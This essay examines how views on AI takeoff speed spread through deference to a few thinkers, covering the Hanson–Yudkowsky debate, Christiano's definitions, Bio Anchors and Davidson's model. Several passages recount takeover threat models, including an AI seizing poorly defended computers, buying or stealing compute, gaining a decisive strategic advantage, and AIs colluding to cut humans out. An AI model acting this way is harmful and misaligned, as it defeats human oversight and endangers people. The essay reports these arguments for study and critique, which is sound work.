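# Deference to a few prominent thinkers in the formation of AI takeoff views

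## Takeoff views, deference and the people involved

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Nobody has observed a complete takeoff, and people who worry about advanced AI have argued since at least 2008 about how long one will last. Many of them took their answer from a few writers, first Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, and later researchers at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), for years the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work. Deference is adopting someone else's view on a question instead of one's own, or without forming one. Everyone defers, mostly with good reason, but the usual reasons are weaker for questions about takeoff.

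### Fast and slow takeoff

A fast takeoff lasts days to months, with little warning from weaker systems. Yudkowsky described one in a 2011 public debate with the economist Robin Hanson, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the transcript. In his scenario, a small programming team has a deep new insight, combines it with other scientists' published work, and builds, in its basement, an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. That AI makes a smarter version of itself, which makes a smarter one still. Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for this. "Foom" is the debaters' slang for the sudden jump in ability.

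In a slow takeoff, weaker AI has already changed the economy before the strongest systems arrive. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now doubles about every 25 years, as the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) notes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. That is just under 3% growth a year, whereas doubling in four years requires about 19% a year. So on the slow view, people live through several years of unusually fast growth before it becomes explosive.

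"Slow" is a misleading word for a gradual takeoff. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, modelled one and predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He expected clearly superhuman AI within another year. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous at every point but still too steep to ski down safely.

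Writers also define the labels differently. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days. Contributors to LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* page describe a "soft" takeoff as one lasting years or decades. Writers also measure from different starting points. Bostrom measures from human-level AI to superintelligence, whereas the main measure in Davidson's own summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and stops at 100%, which is roughly where Bostrom starts. AI Impacts, a research group, calls the criteria for a takeoff generally ambiguous. Two people who both say they expect a slow takeoff can differ by a factor of ten in how long they expect it to last, so someone who adopts the word without a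 definition learns very little from it.

Takeoff speed is separate from timelines, which are forecasts of when a given level of AI will arrive. Suppose Ana expects human-level AI in 2030 and superintelligence ten years later, while Marek expects human-level AI in 2070 and superintelligence the following week. Ana has the shorter timeline, but Marek expects the faster takeoff. Neither forecast determines how likely they think catastrophe is. Ana may expect a bad outcome because a gradual takeoff leaves it to competing firms and governments with nobody in charge, while Marek may be hopeful because he trusts the one team that builds superintelligence. Alexander describes both possibilities. He also explains that speed matters for planning because a fast takeoff requires safety work to be ready beforehand, without trial and error on slightly weaker systems, while a slow one leaves time to test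 those systems and involve governments.

The questions constrain each other a little. On Christiano's test, the four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling begins, so anyone who expects a slow takeoff with the one-year doubling starting in 2032 must expect the four-year doubling to start by 2028. But this constraint is too weak for evidence about one question to substitute for evidence about another. People often confuse the questions, and much of the evidence on deference in this area concerns timelines or the probability of catastrophe rather than takeoff.

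### The writers and their readers

Yudkowsky is an AI theorist who co-founded the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley. By Alexander's account, he expected takeoff to last between a few hours and a few years, depending on where one starts counting. Hanson, of George Mason University, did early work on prediction markets. He expected AI to spread through the economy roughly as farming and industry had, probably starting with computer emulations of human brains. The two debated in blog posts in late 2008. Alexander says he was one of thousands of readers, and that the exchange has "a kind of iconic status" among transhumanists, people who hope to improve the human condition radically through technology.

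Bostrom is a philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. His book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a general audience, and in it he judged a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. Christiano took over from Hanson in arguing for a gradual takeoff with his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, though Alexander reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

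Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, drew on his colleagues' research there for a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history. The best known of the reports behind the essays is Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors (2020), which forecasts timelines for transformative AI from estimates of the computation it would need. Davidson's later report covers takeoff speed.

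Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who worked at OpenAI and later led work on the scenario *AI 2027*, leans towards short timelines and a fast takeoff. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, has long doubted the older arguments for alarm. In 2022 he started a dispute over whether Yudkowsky's track record justified the weight people gave his views.

Most of the readers were on two websites. LessWrong is a forum about rational thinking that grew out of Overcoming Bias, the blog where Hanson and Yudkowsky had their debate. The Effective Altruism Forum serves a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good; its members often go by "EAs". These communities are small and they overlap. MIRI published the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate as a book. Hanson, Yudkowsky's leading critic, was a research associate at Bostrom's institute. Luke Muehlhauser, whose *Facing the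 Intelligence Explosion* argues that machines will surpass human intelligence this century, went from running MIRI to a research post at Open Philanthropy. These ties don't prove that anyone copied anyone, but they do make agreement between MIRI and Open Philanthropy weaker evidence than agreement between two groups that had never met.

### Deferring, and keeping track of it

In *Deferring*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2022) distinguishes two reasons people defer. Epistemic deferring means giving more weight to someone's view because they are better placed to know. Deferring to authority means going along with a view because a social contract calls for it, as when an employee carries out a manager's plan. A reader who expects a fast takeoff because Bostrom spent years on the question is deferring epistemically. A new hire who writes plans for a slow takeoff because the team leader chose that scenario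 is deferring to authority, and may privately think the scenario is wrong.

A new hire who adopts her boss's assumption for the sake of a project can come to believe it over time, because the boss often does know more. Cotton-Barratt adds that high-status people may like it when juniors seem to have reached the same views independently, which gives juniors a reason to present borrowed views as their own.

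Deference also differs from modesty. A modest person averages the opinions around them, perhaps weighted by expertise. *Epistemic deference*, a note on Issa Rice's website, points out that a deferential person can instead pick one individual to follow. Someone who follows Yudkowsky this way may end up with a very confident minority opinion and no particular expertise to support it.

Writers on these forums distinguish between an independent impression and an all-things-considered view. An independent impression is what a person would believe from the arguments alone. It can draw on other people's reasons, but not on the mere fact that they hold the view. An all-things-considered view is what the person believes after also taking other people's opinions into account. According to the EA Forum's *Independent impression* entry, the idea came up on Overcoming Bias when a commenter, Rolf Nelson,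 complained that there was no accepted term for an opinion held before factoring in everyone else's. The blogger Hal Finney asked readers for a name, and Yudkowsky proposed "independent impression".

A reader might work through the arguments and put the chance of a fast takeoff at 20%, while an expert she trusts says 60%. If she gives the two estimates equal weight, her independent impression is 20% and her all-things-considered view is 40%. Giving the expert a quarter of the weight would make the latter 30%. If she tells a friend only "40%", he cannot tell that the expert's opinion has half the weight. He may then count that opinion twice if he has already heard the expert say 60%. Unlabelled numbers can also contribute to an information cascade, in which people rationally follow those before them and their own evidence never reaches the group.

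Splitting the difference is convenient but can be badly wrong. In a comment on Joey Savoie's *Deference Culture in EA* (2022), a user called Emrik points out that two people with separate evidence should sometimes move past each other's estimates. Suppose the reader and the expert both started at 10% and then looked at entirely different material. The reader's material moved her odds from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25, and the expert's moved his from 1:9 to 3:2, a factor of 13.5. Applying both factors to the starting odds gives 27:8, or about 77%, which is higher than either estimate. If the expert had instead already read everything she had, and weighed it well, his 60% would already account for her evidence, and she should adopt it. Her 40% is right in neither case. She chose it as a hedge because she doesn't know how much their evidence overlaps or how far to trust the expert.

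Philosophers have a concept similar to the independent impression. In *Six Roles for Inclination*, a person is "inclined" toward their original conclusion if the reasoning behind it still seems sound to them, even though they accept that the experts are probably right. The paper argues that such inclinations can make a group of inquirers more accurate, which is a reason to report the 20% along with the 40%.

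### The case for deferring, and why takeoff strains it

For most questions, a person can find someone else who would judge the same facts better. Cotton-Barratt concludes that anyone who wants accuracy above all, and is willing to find out what that person thinks, should defer. Forming an independent view on takeoff takes a newcomer considerable work, since the Hanson–Yudkowsky book alone is more than 700 pages long. Savoie, who co-founded a charity incubator, compares newcomers to drivers who have never looked under the hood and should listen to the mechanic. Someone who has spent thousands of hours working on cars has less need to, and Savoie thinks experienced members of the movement should defer much less than beginners.

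Commenters disagreed in the replies about how much deference is too much. Stefan Schubert argued that people by default overrate their own beliefs, and that effective altruists, though better than most, still defer too little. Another commenter answered that on philosophical questions and long-range predictions, most experts have little advantage over a bright, quantitative student. Kokotajlo also wanted less deference, and said it had frustrated him on AI timelines in particular (he did not mention takeoff speed). Schubert and his critics disagree about whether spending time on a question like this makes people more accurate. Working on cars does, because people can check whether the engine starts.

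It is much harder to say whether early deference makes sense for takeoff. Cotton-Barratt recommends deferring early on when learning a field that has something like agreed measures of progress, and deliberately leaves out fields that have none. Takeoff looks like one of the fields he leaves out, because its specialists haven't agreed on the point from which to measure it.

There have also been very few specialists. In the 2011 debate Yudkowsky called Hanson the strongest critic of a localized intelligence explosion, with "no obvious second contender". Yudkowsky may have missed critics he hadn't read, but a newcomer in 2011 who wanted to poll the experts would still have had few people to ask. And the experts may not be a fair sample of those who have considered the arguments. Emrik, in a reply to Cotton-Barratt, suspects that experts on existential risk became experts partly because of what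 they already believed. Someone who read the case for a fast takeoff in 2008 and found it silly probably didn't go on to specialize in the subject.

Prominent thinkers argue about takeoff from analogies because there is no earlier takeoff to check their views against. Hanson pointed to farming and industry, where the first movers gained only a modest advantage. Yudkowsky pointed to the rise of human intelligence, which left chimpanzees far behind. Both analogies describe real events, but they don't show which one AI will resemble. Alexander calls this kind of exchange "reference class tennis".

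Feedback is also slow. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether a forecast was right, but someone who predicted a fast takeoff in 2008 could wait decades to find out. The prediction is hard to test early because it allows for a long period of little apparent change, so a quiet decade would hardly count against it. Most people who defer on takeoff also never get to question the person they defer to. They have read an essay or two and are guessing what that person would say about a case the essays don't cover, which Cotton-Barratt describes as deferring with "zero bandwidth".

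## How early fast-takeoff arguments became the starting point

The argument for a fast takeoff starts with the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

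But he didn't say how long it would take. His reasoning holds whether each machine needs ten years to design the next one or the whole series finishes over a weekend. An argument for a fast takeoff also needs assumptions about how large each improvement is and how quickly the next one follows. Yudkowsky added these in his 2008 debate with Hanson.

### Yudkowsky's argument in 2008

In the posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky began by arguing that natural selection improved animal brains at a steady or slightly rising pace for hundreds of millions of years. Human brains then stayed roughly the same for ten thousand years while human knowledge grew more or less exponentially. In both cases, the process that produced the gains didn't improve much itself. Producing humans didn't make natural selection work any better, and scientists can't use what they learn to rewire their own neurons,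 but an AI could do the equivalent by rewriting its own code.

Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. A $100 bond at 10% pays $300 over thirty years if the owner spends the interest every year. If she reinvests it, she ends up with about $1,745. Reinvesting changes the growth from linear (y = mt) to exponential (dy/dt = my). Exponential growth can still be slow, so this alone doesn't imply a fast takeoff.

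The prediction of a fast takeoff depends mostly on a further claim, that a self-improving AI would almost certainly either stall or run away. Suppose each improvement lets the AI find 0.9 further improvements on average. One improvement then leads to a total of ten, including itself, before the process stops. If each improvement leads to 1.1 more, the fiftieth round alone brings about 117, and later rounds bring more. A gentle takeoff needs returns that diminish at exactly the right rate, which Yudkowsky thought very unlikely. He also saw no sign that evolution had run into diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence, since the human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size.

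Yudkowsky also expected hardware to help. A slowly improving AI could take over poorly defended computers on the internet, and chips run at billions of cycles a second, whereas neurons fire one or two hundred times a second. He suspected that a mind roughly as formidable as a human's could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or maybe even one from 1996, though he said he had no real numbers behind this estimate. The estimate fits the "brain in a box in a basement" he described at the live debate in 2011.

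Yudkowsky was more cautious about the details of a takeoff than the word "foom" suggests. He didn't think anyone could calculate its course. He expected it to take weeks or hours, but wrote that his argument would work just as well if it took two years.

### Four pieces of evidence

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel (2022) lists the four justifications that stood out to him from the debate and finds them weak. Together, they have to show that the jump would be sudden, happen inside one project, and need little computing power.

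One justification is the size of the human genome, which takes up about 750 megabytes. Yudkowsky believed that at least 90% of this was junk, which leaves at most 75 megabytes to specify the whole body. This is a decent reason to think that a small team could write the code for a mind. But short code can need an enormous amount of computation or, like a newborn baby, years of experience before it does anything clever. Garfinkel finds it plausible that about ten million lines of code would be enough to train a system that can do whatever a given person can, but he points out that computing power could still be the main bottleneck.

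Yudkowsky also thought that the brain doesn't look very complicated. After reading up on cognitive science, he guessed that researchers needed about ten more deep insights to build an AI, though he admitted that this was hard to quantify. Even if ten is right, the last insight need not matter more than the others. If different laboratories find one every few years, and each makes AI somewhat more useful, takeoff will be slow. A sudden jump requires AI to be of little use until researchers find the final insight. For the jump to be local, a single team must find that insight and keep it from everyone else.

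The gap between chimpanzees and humans is the best of the four. The two species share about 95% of their DNA and almost all their brain areas, yet chimpanzees do no science. So a modest change in design can make a huge difference to results, which is some evidence for a sudden takeoff. Hanson attributed the gap to culture: language let humans accumulate discoveries across generations, and chimpanzees couldn't copy them. Competing AI developers can copy each other, so on this account the gap is a poor guide to whether one project would leave the rest behind. The gap is also weak evidence for a jump on a small computer, because the human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's. In 2008, Yudkowsky had called the comparison only a light suggestion and allowed that it might not apply to AI.

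The last justification is that natural selection is a simple, stupid process and still produced the human mind. But selection needed hundreds of millions of years and an immense number of animals. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that evolving an AI this way might require a computer the size of the Moon. If anything, this example counts against the basement scenario. It supports the conclusion only if insight can replace nearly all of that computation, which Hanson doubted.

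Garfinkel, who was working from rough notes a few years old, leaves out the feedback loop, which Yudkowsky considered the biggest factor. The weakness of the other four factors doesn't refute it, but it does leave much less reason to think the loop would start suddenly, in one place and on cheap hardware.

### Hanson's case for content and computing power

Hanson agreed that machines would eventually do much of the world's thinking and that economic growth could become very fast as a result. He mainly disputed that one project could get far ahead of everyone else. People who took "fast takeoff" from the debate as a single idea were therefore accepting two claims, one about speed and one about a single project's lead, and Hanson accepted something close to the first.

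Hanson's argument depends on distinguishing a mind's architecture (its basic design) from its content (its knowledge and skills). He compared minds to cities. Someone could lay out a better-planned New York in the desert, but few people would move there, because New York's value lies in thousands of details accumulated over time. Douglas Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, the self-improving program that Yudkowsky admired, had concluded from it that AI learned slowly because it knew so little. Lenat then started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, and Hanson thought this reasonable.

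Hanson argued in 2011 that most successes in AI came when hardware got cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power. Garfinkel thinks later progress fits Hanson's side better, though Hanson wasn't picturing anything like deep learning. Hanson also cited the historical case of Douglas Engelbart's team, which built the mouse and a working hypertext system in the 1960s and deliberately used its own tools to make better tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to a dominant position.

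Hanson also estimated how much growth the basement scenario requires. Twenty deep insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million. He considered that nowhere near enough, because the AI starts out less capable than one person and has to overtake the whole world. He guessed that it would have to improve by a factor of more than 10^20 in roughly a week.

Garfinkel's post says Yudkowsky suggested that economic output could plausibly rise by this much in little more than a week. The number was Hanson's, and Yudkowsky replied that it "doesn't sound right" unless one means the tail end, after the AI has nanotechnology. He expected that it would take some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, and that it would then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology and by more afterwards. Garfinkel quotes this reply in a footnote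 and reasonably says that even ten orders of magnitude would be an extreme prediction. But Hanson and Yudkowsky may not have been measuring the same thing. Hanson meant something like economic output, whereas Yudkowsky defended his view by citing how much faster a mind could do science if it wasted less thought. A thousandfold gain in thinking speed doesn't imply a thousandfold gain in output if experiments and factories take as long as before.

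### From an open problem to a bestselling book

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) recast the dispute as a question about how much intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He borrowed the letter k from nuclear physics, where it stands for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. If k is below 1, self-improvement dies out. If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the world economy gradually, which was roughly Hanson's view. If k is well above 1 and the gains come quickly, there is an intelligence explosion.

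Yudkowsky illustrated k with the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. It had a k of 1.0006 and doubled every two minutes, because some of the neutrons were released with a delay. With the same k from undelayed neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. The example shows that a fast takeoff also requires short delays between rounds of improvement, though Yudkowsky wasn't arguing that AI resembles uranium. An AI with a high k could still take years to take off if each round had to wait for new chip factories. In his explosion scenario, the AI avoids this wait by rewriting its software and by buying or stealing access to existing computers.

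He still leaned towards an intelligence explosion, but he called the size of the returns an open problem and wrote that researchers did not understand well how hard it is to improve a general AI. The paper therefore did not give readers good reason to be certain of a fast takeoff.

Bostrom made a similar argument in *Superintelligence* the following year. He treated the speed of a takeoff as "optimization power" (the effort and skill that go into improving the AI) divided by "recalcitrance" (how hard the AI is to improve). He argued that optimization power would grow as people became interested, and grow faster once the AI did most of the work on itself. Recalcitrance would probably fall, for instance because spare hardware would be available. Both changes would make takeoff faster, though Bostrom didn't rule out a slow one.

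Critics responded almost at once. In *Superintelligence 6* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace set out the argument in steps, said she didn't think it held, and asked readers to tell her if she wasn't doing it justice. Several agreed with her. One commenter objected that projects often attract more effort without growing large enough to rival the rest of the world. Another asked why an AI that could read extremely fast wouldn't already have read most of the internet on its way to human level. If it had, no stock of unread knowledge would be left to produce a sudden jump.

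### Why the risk case needed a fast takeoff

In the classic case for AI risk, one project's AI goes from unimpressive to overwhelmingly capable before anyone can catch up. It then has what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of the world. Its goals then determine what happens and nobody can correct them, so the programmers have to get them right beforehand. Watching the AI while it is weak won't help much, because the programmers can learn little from its behaviour at that stage about what it will do once it is strong. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that a single misstep could be fatal.

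Several of these steps are weaker if takeoff is slower. Rivals may stay close behind, and developers can learn from failures that don't kill anyone. Garfinkel calls fast takeoff arguably the central premise of the classic arguments. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay on the EA Forum, also describes it as Bostrom's main reason for expecting a decisive advantage. Hanson had argued to Yudkowsky in 2008 that if a takeoff lasted two years and the AI was visible after one, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. His argument therefore depended on the AI taking the world by surprise, and a fast takeoff was the most obvious way that could happen.

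In the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky also pointed out that disaster didn't depend on a single winner, because AIs as a group could leave humans behind, even if none of them got ahead of the others, and could then agree to cut humans out. Hanson replied that the AIs would have to preserve the institutions that kept peace among themselves, and that these would protect humans too. That exchange takes up about a page. Yudkowsky was still talking about one dangerous project when he and Muehlhauser met Karnofsky in 2013. According to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he had little hope of approaching a project thirty years later that was "about to destroy the world" and giving it results that would make its AI safe.

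### The counter-arguments of 2018

In *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano answered the chimpanzee argument by arguing that evolution never selected chimpanzees for general usefulness, so it is not very surprising that usefulness appeared abruptly. AI developers, he argued, aim at usefulness from the start and will exploit whatever weaker systems can do. Before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, somebody will have built a slightly worse one that should also have large effects. AI Impacts published its own examination of the arguments for discontinuous progress in the same year.

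Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay in a published transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He accepted that every breakthrough has precursors but denied that an earlier system with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact. He asked which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's value. He also argued that evolution can't have added many genes between chimpanzees and humans, so some small change in design must bring in a wide range of abilities at once. AI researchers, he argued, could stumble on such a change too. He doubted that weaker AI would get past regulators quickly enough to double the world economy before stronger AI arrived.

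I think Christiano's reply to the chimpanzee argument is enough to answer the confident version of it. A single case, in which evolution was selecting for something else, can't show that a jump is the likely outcome. It can show that a jump is possible, and Yudkowsky said some of his examples were only meant to show what Christiano hadn't ruled out. Yudkowsky's remark about regulators also exposes a problem with measuring takeoff by economic output. If AI improves smoothly but firms and governments adopt it slowly, output might double in one year without first doubling over four years. Christiano's test would then classify the takeoff as fast even though the technology never jumped.

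It is unclear how many people changed their minds after 2018. Garfinkel writes that many in the field have come to find the arguments for a sudden takeoff less compelling, for the kinds of reasons critics had given. He was well placed to notice, but he gives no count, and he doesn't show that reading the critics changed their minds. Deep learning also advanced a great deal in those years, which could have changed minds by itself.

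### Deference or persuasion?

Garfinkel infers from this that Yudkowsky had been far more confident of catastrophe than his arguments justified, since they relied on a premise with important gaps. The same criticism may not apply to the readers who followed him. They may have met the best-developed case available, believed it to a reasonable degree, and changed their minds when somebody wrote a better one, as good reasoners often do.

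The dates count somewhat against the kinder reading. Hanson published objections from 2008, in the same debate that made the case for a fast takeoff, and Grace's readers added more in 2014. The commenter who asked about unread knowledge came close to Christiano's point that people will exploit weaker systems first. Christiano himself commented a week later, on Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). If similar objections persuaded few people in 2014 and many after 2018, something other than the objections had changed. Christiano may have put them more clearly, and he offered a definition that people could apply. Or readers may have given his essay more weight because he wrote it, in which case the move away from fast takeoff was partly deference too.

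Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who replied to Garfinkel, counts it in Yudkowsky's favour that effective altruists moved strongly towards his views over the previous decade. This is consistent with Garfinkel's claim, because Ngo is talking about Yudkowsky's views in general, and people can become more worried about AI while expecting a slower takeoff. But it is hard to tell from outside whether Yudkowsky persuaded effective altruists or they deferred to him.

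Telling the two apart requires looking at what changes people's minds. Someone persuaded by the chimpanzee argument should become less confident if that argument fails, but should not change their view if Yudkowsky announces a new opinion without giving reasons. Someone who defers to Yudkowsky should do the opposite. Most people will do some of both, so the most informative cases are those where the argument and its author no longer support the same conclusion, such as when the author drops it without explanation.

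Researchers could create such cases in an experiment by giving newcomers the same argument for a fast takeoff, with Bostrom's name on half the copies and no name on the rest. Any average difference between the two groups' estimates would measure the effect of the name. The participants would have to be people who don't recognize the argument, which excludes most of those whose views matter here. The researchers would also have to specify how many months count as "fast".

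For people already in the field, dated records of their views would be better evidence than memories. The most useful records would separate a person's independent impression from their all-things-considered view, both before and after they read Christiano's essay. If people who never read it changed their views as much as those who did, they may have followed friends who had read it or reacted to the same news about AI.

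The audience at the 2011 debate voted before and after on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate more of the world than the first farming and industrial societies had. This question was more about concentration of power than speed. Beforehand, 45 people sided with Yudkowsky and 40 with Hanson. After about ninety minutes of argument, 32 sided with Yudkowsky and 33 with Hanson, so a good many people had become undecided. The audience seems to have been responding to arguments more than following a favourite, but the moderator called the tally highly unscientific, and there was no comparison group. Hanson also played down his narrow win, remarking that contrarians usually win such debates.

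## How a funder's reports came to supply the numbers

The arguments of 2008 to 2018 contained analogies and a few rough guesses, but no detailed forecast that readers could take apart and adjust. Two researchers at Open Philanthropy then each produced one. Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors (2020) estimates timelines, and Tom Davidson's report (2023) estimates takeoff speed. Open Philanthropy wanted Cotra's forecast for its own use. According to Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), the organization had about $20 billion, probably most of the money in AI safety, and asked Cotra to work out when human-level AI would arrive.

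### How Bio Anchors works

Cotra forecast "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She compared the computation needed to train such an AI with the computation a developer could afford in a given year. Her forecast date is the first year in which a developer could afford enough.

Nobody knows the required amount, so Cotra estimated it in six ways, each based on a biological comparison. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* lists them, and three start from the processing power of the human brain. A brain has about 10^15 synapses, and each fires about once a second. If each firing counts as one floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of computer arithmetic, the brain does about 10^15 FLOP per second. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's, had estimated a range of 10^13 to 10^17. Cotra guessed that an AI would be about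 ten times less efficient than a brain and used 10^16.

Training a network takes far more computation than running it. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, calculated the training requirement as F × H × KP^α. F is the computation the network does per second. P is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training, which she put at about 3 × 10^14. K and α describe how much more training data larger networks need, with α at roughly 0.8.

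H is the horizon length, or how long the network has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. Someone playing a slot machine finds out in a second, while someone starting a company may wait ten years. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. Training takes a thousand times as much compute if the horizon is a thousand times longer, so she split the brain-based estimate into short-, medium- and long-horizon versions.

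The other three anchors are stranger. The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a person's brain does while growing up, about 10^24 FLOP. Cotra moved this estimate up by about three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and ruled out the lowest values, since a company would probably have built transformative AI already if so little computation were enough. The genome anchor treats the roughly 750 million bytes of human DNA as the parameters. The evolution anchor adds up the computation in every animal brain since the first neurons. Cotra assumed 10^21 animals alive at any time, each about as capable as a nematode worm and doing 10^4 FLOP per second, over 10^16 seconds, for a total of 10^41 FLOP.

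The table combines Cotra's weights with her median requirements, which a commenter on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) copied from the last part of the report.

| Anchor | FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
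| Brain, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's judgement, and she wrote that other people's would differ. For example, she gave 10% to the last row, in which she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century, but she could see someone defending 25%.

She then estimated how much computation developers could afford. According to Alexander, a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and to double every two years after that, up to about 1% of a country's GDP. She also expected better algorithms to halve the computation required about every two to three years, until they had no more room to improve.

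On the medium-horizon anchor, for example, the training run would have cost $300 quadrillion in 2020. By 2040, better algorithms have cut the requirement a thousandfold, to 3 × 10^31 FLOP, the largest reduction Cotra allowed for this anchor. A dollar buys about 250 times as much computation as it did in 2020, so a $100 billion budget buys about 2.6 × 10^30 FLOP, roughly a twelfth of what is needed. If hardware keeps improving and budgets keep growing at the same rates, the budget covers the training run around 2044. Cotra's overall median is later because the long-horizon and evolution anchors require far more computation.

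Her combined forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The answer depends on her choices even more than this range suggests. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the chance by 2036 as 18% on her best guess, 2% on her conservative settings and 45% on her aggressive ones. The conservative settings gave a median of 2090. Alexander changed the weights, the growth rates and the spending limit to values he preferred, and the median moved only to about 2065. Daniel Kokotajlo changed each parameter he disagreed with in the same spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030.

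These are the chances that someone could afford the computation, not that someone builds the AI. Cotra expected the model's probabilities to be too high for the next few years, when data or testing might hold developers back, and too low for the distant future, by which time someone might have found another way to build it.

### From a date to a takeoff speed

Davidson built a takeoff forecast on top of Bio Anchors. In his report for Open Philanthropy, takeoff runs from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate 100%, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organizations would profit from automating the tasks and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run all the AI copies the work requires.

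AI that could automate 20% of tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion. Davidson called the choice of 20% fairly arbitrary. He thought 5% was too low because one success such as driverless cars might reach it, and 50% too high because AI might already have transformed the economy by then. He measured what AI could do, so slow adoption by firms doesn't distort his result as it would Christiano's test of economic output. But it is hard to tell what share of tasks AI could automate, whereas anyone can look up economic output.

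Davidson estimated the time from the 20% mark to the 100% mark by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is the extra effective compute (computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) that developers need to get from one mark to the other. His best guess was four orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times as much, but he considered anything from one to eight plausible. The speed is how quickly effective compute grows in the largest training run. Effective compute is the product of the quality of the algorithms, the computation a dollar buys, and the dollars spent, so the speed depends on how quickly each of these grows.

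If humans did all the work, effective compute would grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, and takeoff would last about eight years. A more careful model of human investment raised the estimate to twelve years. Davidson then let AI do part of the research, which lowered the estimate to about five. AI that automates some research tasks brings better algorithms and chips sooner, and it enlarges the economy that pays for the next training run. The next system automates more tasks, and the cycle repeats.

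Suppose a research project requires ten equally long tasks. If AI does five of them instantly, the researchers only have to do the other five, so they finish twice as fast. If it does nine, they finish ten times as fast. Davidson's equations are more complicated, but progress in them also speeds up as AI takes over more tasks.

Davidson then ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. This brought the median down to about three years, partly because he allowed that AI research might be easier to automate than other work. Finally, he adjusted the results by eye to get his own view.

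| Chance that takeoff is shorter | Model | Davidson's own view |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 20% | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 20 years |

His own range is wider because the model leaves out sudden jumps near human level, which would shorten takeoff, and delays in training and deploying AI, which would lengthen it. Someone who remembers only "three years" misses the one-in-ten chance of a takeoff under four months and the equal chance of one over twenty years. These figures are also conditional on full automation by 2100.

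Davidson found that in his model, takeoff tends to be faster if human-level AI is easier to build, so a shorter timeline usually comes with a faster takeoff. When it is easier to build, developers reach the 20% mark while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's AI chips. They can then cover much of the remaining distance by buying more chips, without waiting for better ones.

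The model also gave a median date of 2043 for AI that can do all cognitive tasks, ten years earlier than Bio Anchors, mostly because Davidson included AI's own contribution to research and allowed for more spending. But he used Cotra's distribution for the computation required. Any error in that distribution affects both forecasts, so their agreement is weak evidence for either.

Davidson also assumed that AI improves continuously as people put more effort into algorithms, which is very close to what Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about. His figure is therefore a good estimate of how long a gradual takeoff would last, but poor evidence about whether takeoff will be gradual. Anyone who adopts it as a general forecast has mostly sided with Christiano, perhaps without noticing.

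### How the numbers spread

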